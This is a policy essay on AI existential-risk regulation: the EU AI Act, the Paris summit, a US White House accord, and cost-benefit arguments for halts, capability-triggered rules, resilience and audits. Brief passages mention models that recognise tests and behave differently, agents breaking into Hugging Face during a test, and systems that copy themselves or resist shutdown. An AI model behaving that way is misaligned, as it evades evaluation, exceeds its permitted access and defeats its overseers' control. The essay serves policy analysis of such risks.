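On one part of the EU's AI Act, talk of existential risk added support for a rule that critics of such talk also wanted. The Future of Life Institute lobbied for the Act to cover general-purpose models. In April 2023 more than fifty researchers and organisations mostly concerned with present harms, including Gebru and Hanna of DAIR, published a brief asking for the same thing. The two sides disagreed about extinction, but both feared that developers would escape responsibility if the law applied only to the businesses that used their models.

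The strongest opposition to binding rules came from governments. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models should regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France and Germany each had a promising young AI company, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, and feared that binding rules would hold it back. Concern about economic competition is enough to explain the governments' position, without reference to the image of an all-powerful machine. The final law did impose binding duties, though they are lighter than the European Parliament had wanted.

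Article 2 of the Act exempts AI systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research, which bears on the fear that alarm will lead to the regulation of science. It also exempts research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university group can therefore train a model, study how it deceives people and publish the results without any duties under the Act. The exemption ends if the university later sells the model.

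For general-purpose models with systemic risk, some duties apply during development. A developer has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which may be before training ends. But the Act generally applies to models that companies put on the market, and its introductory part suggests that a model used only for internal work may fall outside it. That gap is strange if the worry is loss of control, because a company's most dangerous AI system could be one used only inside the laboratory to help build its successor.

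Events since the Act passed give critics a better case. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for high-risk uses, which protect people from harms such as unfair rejection for a job, but left the main duties for general-purpose models on schedule. We would expect this if talk of extinction were distracting regulators from present harms. However, the delay has two possible explanations that have little to do with extinction. The Commission said the technical standards companies needed weren't ready, and industry had been complaining about red tape for years.

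### The Paris summit

The Paris summit in February 2025 was close to a test of what happens when governments stop discussing existential risk. At the first summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union had signed a declaration that warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The French hosts renamed the event the AI Action Summit and gave more attention to investment, jobs, the environment and access to AI in poorer countries. About 60 countries signed the final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

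If talk of catastrophe had been holding back action on present harms, some progress should have followed. The statement gave the environment and workers more attention than its predecessors had, but it was not binding. Britain and the United States refused to sign it. The British government said the statement lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In the same week, the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed law to help people claim compensation for damage caused by AI.

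That withdrawal is especially difficult to reconcile with the distraction argument, because the proposal dealt with present harms and was dropped just as governments were talking less about extinction. One summit isn't much evidence, and a change of US president a few weeks earlier had altered the politics of AI. But opponents of regulation at the Paris summit rejected rules on present harms as readily as rules on future ones.

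The reasons Vance gave in his speech for pursuing AI were jobs, industry and American leadership, not the danger of an all-powerful machine. The speech therefore also gives little support to the idea that warnings about such a machine make governments race to build it.

### Washington before the accord

The American debate in 2025 and early 2026 was largely about whether states could keep passing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on such laws. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the following March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". A House draft in June 2026 would have frozen state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the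 dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state legislators signed a letter against the freeze.

That June, the administration did start to review frontier models before their release, on a voluntary basis. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) attributes the order to worries about cybersecurity. The way the details were worked out is the best evidence of possible capture in any of these cases. In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other large companies met officials at the White House to discuss how the reviews would work. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government did not publish the rules and that smaller laboratories were unhappy about it.

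Secrecy favours the firms involved in the discussions, because other companies can't prepare for rules they haven't seen. But without seeing the rules, we can't tell whether those firms shaped them to their advantage. It is also unclear how much concern about existential risk influenced the rules, since a government might want to review models just because they are good at hacking.

In September Amodei and Altman asked for stronger safeguards, including a role for government. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, the third time in three days that he had rejected calls for safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, from Scripps News, reports that he also said the government already had "tremendous criminal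 and regulatory power" over AI companies. Altman wrote that no competitive pressure could justify recklessness.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four things:

- controls on its models during training and use, covering cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems
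- an internal team to check that the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board to oversee the results

The accord covers controls during training, which is part of research and development, so on paper it applies to research more directly than much of the AI Act does. But it creates no legal duty, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, as the National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. It also doesn't specify what the auditors should test. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

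Companies warned of catastrophe, and the government gave them rules that they could break without penalty, as Kayser-Bril's theory of deflection would predict. But two of the main companies had asked for more regulation than they got. The accord, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), even says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". A cynic can reply that the companies risked nothing by asking for regulation from a president who has just refused it three times. We could test that by watching what they do when Congress considers a bill.

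The accord fits better with the complaint that a small group sets the terms. Six companies and the White House agreed on it, and no legislature debated it. The companies will also meet regularly to write the standards that others use to judge them.

The administration also suspects capture. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). He has also opened an investigation into several leading AI companies under existing law. The capture argument's measurable role in this debate has therefore mainly been as a reason to reject new regulation, a use Wei and colleagues had warned was possible.

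### After October 2026

The Super Intelligence Force, a task force with Ferguson as one of its leaders, began work on 15 October. It has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Its first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Its leaders still told the companies that they would not tolerate late reports of incidents. Under its charter, the task force would examine whether reporting should become a legal duty and what harm excessive regulation might do, according to the Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

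On 3 December, officials and the six companies set deadlines for the accord, though missing them breaks no law. The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

Congress may be about to go further. Democrats won both houses in the elections of 3 November, and Wiener won a seat in the House. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Because the question combined AI with data centres, the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking of catastrophe. Voters also passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data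 centres, which suggests that many were still thinking about electricity, water and noise after two months of headlines about extinction.

Several of the new proposals would regulate development more heavily than SB 1047. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Their criteria for superintelligence include a system's ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when someone tries to shut it down. The ban would cover systems that companies already have if meeting one criterion is enough, but it might not apply for years if a system must meet them all, so people who worry about panic have reason to examine the definition closely. The bill has not passed, and Trump could veto it.

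The FRONTIER Act has a better chance because it began with support from both parties. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development of a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The original version would also have barred states from imposing their own duties on safety disclosure, audits and incident reports, though it kept state rules that protect children. In November its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, published changes that would let stricter state laws survive. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the new version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Narayanan had suggested that it was better to regulate this process than computing power. The bill's Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

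At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, proposed that Congress deal with catastrophic risks, which cross state lines, while the states keep their authority over deepfakes, fraud and children's safety online. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that the other speakers, from a technology trade group and a privacy organisation, also wanted more oversight but disagreed about how much of it should be federal. Under Fiefia's plan, catastrophic risks and everyday harms would compete less for the same legislators' time. But the plan depends on Congress passing a law, and he intends to bring back his own bill on frontier models in the coming session.

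## What should policy do while researchers disagree?

Some policies make sense whether the risk of an AI catastrophe is 0.1% or 10%, while others make sense only if one side is right. A government that can tell them apart can adopt the first kind before researchers agree.

### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure costs *C* and removes a fraction *r* of the risk of a catastrophe that would cost *L*. If the probability of the catastrophe is *p*, the measure prevents an expected loss of *p* × *r* × *L*. It is worth its cost when

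*p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

If *C* is 1, *r* is 0.1 and *L* is 1,000, the break-even probability is 1%. For a second measure with the same *r* and *L* but a *C* of 0.01, it is 0.01%. Suppose one legislator, Dana, puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% and another, Omar, puts it at 10%. Omar would support the first measure and Dana would oppose it, because 1% lies between their estimates. Both would support the second, although Omar's estimate is a hundred times higher. Estimates of the risk are unreliable, but to decide on a measure, a government needs to know only whether the probability is above or below the break-even point.

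American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules, which puts the lives of 330 million Americans at $3,300 trillion. If *L* is that amount, the expensive measure costs $3.3 trillion, about 12% of a year's American GDP, and the cheap one costs $33 billion. An incident-reporting duty that cost $330 million and removed only a thousandth of the risk would also break even at a risk of 0.01%.

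Economists have made more careful versions of this calculation. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk*, counts only people alive today and starts with a 1% risk over about a decade. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. On these assumptions, the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention each year. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%.

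Whether these numbers justify spending depends on the size of the risk, which researchers dispute. In Jones's equation, the best amount to spend reaches zero when the risk falls to about 0.25% per decade. The superforecasters' median in the 2022 tournament was 0.38% for the whole period to 2100, so somebody who accepts that estimate would spend nothing in this model. Jones says that spending isn't worthwhile when the risk is low and the methods of reducing it are poor. His model also uses one rate of effectiveness for all spending, so it leaves out cheap measures that work unusually well.

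*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly concludes that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to eliminate a 1% risk of catastrophe. The paper treats 1% as LeCun's estimate, but he has put the risk lower. The calculation also assumes that the spending would remove the risk completely, which no policy on offer would do.

*r* can be as controversial as *p*. If a restriction on AI models weakens society's defences, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear, *r* is negative, and a higher probability of catastrophe is a reason against the restriction.

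### When the loss is unlimited

*L* becomes enormous if it includes everyone who might live in the future. Raising it from 1,000 to 10¹⁶ lowers the probability at which the expensive measure breaks even to one in a million billion. Even a very unlikely catastrophe would then justify almost any sacrifice.

Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story by Nick Bostrom. In the story, a mugger promises the mathematician Blaise Pascal such a vast reward for his wallet that handing it over looks rational even if the promise has only a tiny chance of being true. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, Balfour retells the story with a mugger who relies on research into existential risk and humanity's long-term potential.

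One reply is to leave future generations out of the sum. Shulman and Thornley, in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, accept that the argument from future generations "overshoots". It could require governments to cut pensions and medical care to pay for sealed underground colonies, which voters would reject. They therefore count only American deaths and test a ten-year programme against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters:

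- They expect the programme to cost less than $400 billion and to reduce the risk of a catastrophe that kills at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.
- Each American would have at least a five in nine chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the programme saves 181,500 American lives on average.
- At $7 million each, the low end of the government's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
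- Because the benefit might not come for ten years, they discount it by 7% a year, which leaves $646 billion.

The programme would still break even if it reduced the risk by only 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley call 0.1 points a low bar, but they don't derive it from evidence. A sceptic about AI could also say that most of the reduction would come from the spending on nuclear war and pandemics.

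Another reply is that the probabilities in this debate are not tiny. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* points out that people routinely guard against dangers as remote as one in a million. Pilots rehearse for jet engine failure, which happens about once in 400,000 flying hours, and nobody thinks this is unreasonable. A commenter on the essay suggested that a very small probability is suspect when it has no solid evidence behind it. The author preferred to discount a doubtful estimate, perhaps by several orders of magnitude, and then take the result seriously. Someone who thinks Omar's 10% is a thousand times too high would get 0.01%, which is the break-even point for the cheap measure.

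Governments have better reason to use the first reply, because it gives *L* a limit that voters can understand and assumes nothing about how much people should sacrifice for descendants who may never exist.

### Halting and waiting

Every policy has a cost if the risk turns out to be small and another if it turns out to be large.

| Policy | Cost if the risk is small | Cost if the risk is large |
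|---|---|---|
| Halt until safety is shown | Years or decades without better AI, and intrusive monitoring | The same, plus whatever risk remains from secret projects |
| Wait | Very little | No rules or expertise when governments need them |
| Put present harms first and prepare for later ones | Some unnecessary preparation | Preparation may be too small or too late |
| Rules triggered by measured capabilities | Testing and false alarms | Catastrophe if the tests miss a dangerous model |
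| Resilience | Public money, much of it useful anyway | Weak protection against a system that escapes control |
| Gather evidence | Paperwork and some loss of secrecy | Knowledge without protection unless somebody acts on it |

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent system and that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of California's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also restrict research on better algorithms, because these could make small training runs dangerous. Nobody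 could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a halt would deprive people of the benefits of better AI, perhaps for decades, and that the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could leak secrets, industry and financial markets would suffer, and the powers involved could help an authoritarian government. They accept these harms because they consider the alternative worse. They also point out that societies take strict precautions against much smaller risks, as the nuclear industry does. But a strict precaution doesn't have to stop an activity. For example, a second engine makes an airliner safer and still lets it fly.

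If the risk is small, a halt could lead to many deaths. Jones found with an earlier model that people should accept fairly large existential risks from AI if AI would greatly reduce deaths from other causes. *The AI Dilemma*, an essay that extends that model, adds the possibility of a pause for safety work and of economic growth without advanced AI. Growth from other sources weakens the case for taking large risks, because society then gives up less by waiting for safer AI.

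People who would delay new rules, such as Lind, think existing law can handle whatever AI does. If they are right, waiting saves money and avoids laws that fit the technology badly, but if they are wrong, governments will start years late, when AI is much harder to control, as the Collingridge dilemma describes.

*Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, takes a middle position. It advises policymakers and researchers to spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, but accepts that the problem of aligning AI is real and unsolved, and that protective measures will become necessary as general intelligence gets closer. Research on the misbehaviour of today's models should continue in the meantime, because it might provide clues to the larger problem.

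This is a sensible way to divide scarce effort if there is plenty of time. In a July 2025 commentary, Brookings thought there was, because it saw "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing research even at the level of a human technician. That judgement is now badly out of date, because thirteen months later, by Anthropic's own estimate, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development under human supervision. Anyone who accepts the Brookings argument should therefore want the preparations to start sooner than Brookings did. The commentary doesn't specify what evidence should cause governments to change their priorities, so they could keep postponing the change.

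### Rules triggered by a test

With a capability trigger, legislators decide in advance which abilities would be dangerous and which duties follow if a test finds them. For example, a developer might have to stop training if tests showed that its model could copy itself to other computers and resist a shutdown. Until then, the developer would only have to run the tests.

Such a rule can win support from people who disagree about the future. Suppose an immediate halt costs 1 and removes 10% of the risk, as in the first example. Under the rule, testing costs 0.01, and the halt begins only if a model fails the tests. The tests catch four out of five dangerous models, so the rule removes 8% of the risk instead of 10%.

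| | Dana | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe | 0.1% | 10% |
| Chance that the halt ever begins, including false alarms | 2% | 50% |
| Expected cost of the trigger | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| Expected benefit of the trigger | 0.08 | 8 |
| Net benefit of an immediate halt | −0.9 | 9 |

Dana opposes an immediate halt but supports the trigger, because she thinks it will probably never lead to a halt. Omar would prefer to halt now, but he much prefers the trigger to nothing.

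The bargain depends on tests that catch dangerous models in time. Coxon has said that AI models detect when they are being tested and behave differently, so a dangerous model might pass. A test can also come too late, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during one. Developers would therefore have to test models repeatedly during training and in secure conditions. Compute thresholds could still help, because a company knows before training starts roughly how much computation it will use. The law could require testing for models above a threshold and base further regulation on the results.

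One company's promise to halt is a weak trigger because the company can drop it, as Anthropic did. A law would also bind the company's domestic rivals, though not those abroad.

### Resilience

Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to concentrate on resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They divide the measures into four groups. The first protects institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. The second builds the knowledge and skills that good policy needs, such as by hiring technical experts into government. The third is direct defences, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers. Kapoor and Narayanan expect these three groups to be useful whatever AI turns out to be.

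The fourth group of measures is a gamble that includes open release of models, more competition between developers, and several regulators instead of one. Kapoor and Narayanan cautiously recommend these measures because they would spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology. But they admit the same measures could make a superintelligent system harder to control, and they want governments to be ready to change course.

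Resilience is easiest to picture in biology and computer security. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan's May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommends better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and tighter tracking of dangerous materials. These measures would hinder a terrorist whether the instructions came from a chatbot or a library. For computer security, the essay recommends using AI to find weaknesses in the systems of schools, hospitals and power grids before attackers do. When the internet let malicious programs spread around the world, people kept it open and responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for reporting flaws.

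If the existential risk is small, much of this spending is still useful against ordinary criminals and natural epidemics. If the risk is large, the value of the spending depends on the kind of catastrophe. Screening DNA orders could stop a human attacker who needs a supplier, but nobody knows whether such defences would hold against an AI system more capable than the people who built the defences. Omar could reasonably support all of the first three groups and still think them inadequate.

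Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that resilience is also politically difficult. It needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, and the American government is not good at providing them. Restricting a few companies is simpler, and people find it morally satisfying because the companies create the risk. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) treats resilience and risk management as core parts of a competitive national strategy, an argument that might appeal to officials who care mostly about competition with China.

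*AI preparedness*, from the European think tank CFG, applies a similar idea more formally. It describes five possible futures, including an arms race between the United States and China and a world of international cooperation, and selects twenty policy options that perform well in all of them. This method avoids having to estimate how likely each future is, but it favours measures that are acceptable in every one. A costly measure that would prevent extinction in one future and waste money in the other four would probably not be selected, even if that one future were quite likely.

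### Gathering evidence

Disclosure, incident reports and outside audits may prevent little harm by themselves, but they can be valuable if they change a later decision. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 5% chance that incident reports will raise her estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1.9%. She would then support the halt, with a net benefit of 0.9. The chance to learn this is therefore worth 5% of 0.9, or 0.045, to her now, which is more than four times the cost of the cheap measure.

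Governments lack much of this evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that researchers know little about how criminals and other attackers actually use AI. The AI Incident Database collects cases from news reports, so it misses those that journalists don't find or choose not to report. Legal protection for outside researchers who test models would help, as would mandatory reporting.

If the risk is small, companies lose some staff time, and rivals or attackers may learn something from what they publish. If the risk is large, evidence is useful only if somebody has the time and power to act on it, such as a regulator that can delay a release after an alarming audit.

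### Where the common ground ends

In November 2025 Kapoor and Narayanan published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. The forecasters expect AI to transform the world within a decade, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect gradual change. Both groups want developers to be more open and to accept independent audits, and governments to build the capacity to track developments in AI. They also oppose letting AI run critical systems autonomously or improve itself without monitoring.

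This last point goes beyond gathering evidence because it restricts how companies may develop AI. Both camps can agree on it without accepting each other's forecast. If self-improvement is far off, the restriction places little burden on companies, and if it is close, people need to be monitoring it.

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that ordinary compromise can extend this agreement much further. Defending against superintelligence tends to require central control of AI, while defending against people who misuse AI, or use it to gain power, tends to require spreading it widely. A compromise that partly does both might protect against neither danger.

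The two approaches conflict most directly over limits on training, though they agree on some of the facts. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Kapoor and Narayanan also think that restrictions on access can gain only a few months. Scher and colleagues conclude that the halt must be worldwide, and consider it enforceable because advanced training needs thousands of specialised chips. Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that governments should use the months to strengthen their defences. They expect cheaper training to make any such halt either easy to evade or increasingly oppressive, and think a society that had relied on it would be badly exposed when it failed.

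Scher and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper hardware and better algorithms would undermine the agreement they propose, so they want to restrict research too. This means a halt is most feasible now, when evidence of the danger is weakest. A government that waits for proof may be unable to enforce one, but to act sooner it would have to police scientists because of a danger that many of them don't believe in.

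Open release raises a similar problem, because nobody can recall a published model. Omar therefore sees release as a permanent addition to the risk. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that relying on a few closed models is dangerous too. If thousands of products depend on one model, a flaw in it exposes them all, as happened when worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Policymakers could narrow this disagreement by asking about marginal risk, meaning how much a model adds to what an attacker could already do with other tools. The answer may differ between a model that writes convincing spam and one that helps to design a virus, so a single rule for all open models is hard to defend.

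When nobody can prove whether a system is safe, the result depends on who has the burden of proof. The Future of Life Institute has collected more than 71,000 signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence until it has strong public support and there is "broad scientific consensus" that its development will be safe. This puts the burden on developers. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* defends the same approach by comparing appeals to uncertainty about AI with the tactics of people who deny climate change. It argues that uncertainty about whether a technology will kill everyone is a reason for strict oversight.

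In their May 2026 essay, Kapoor and Narayanan place the burden of justifying restrictions on the state. They ask for a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated, when a restriction falls on companies instead of the people who misuse their products, or when it bypasses the normal lawmaking process. They recall that the American government once treated encryption software as a weapon and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who released it. Courts and officials later rolled back the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

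Physicists faced an extreme version of this question when some people feared that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle collider on Long Island, might destroy the Earth. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* discusses a standard under which the annual chance of catastrophe would have to be far below one in a million billion, and concedes that some cost-benefit analyses would find this too strict. No AI developer could meet such a standard, because no tested theory exists for calculating the risk. A requirement for scientific consensus could also go unmet indefinitely, given how little researchers have converged so far.

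It may be fairer to divide the burden of proof according to who can obtain the evidence. It is reasonable to require a developer to show that it can shut down its model, that the model is hard to steal and that outsiders have tested it, since only the developer controls the access needed to check. A government that wants to stop all large training runs is making a claim about the whole technology, and should have to show why lesser measures would fail. Omar will think this leaves too much risk, and Dana may resent the cost of the tests, but neither has to accept the other's estimate of the risk before the developer starts gathering its evidence.
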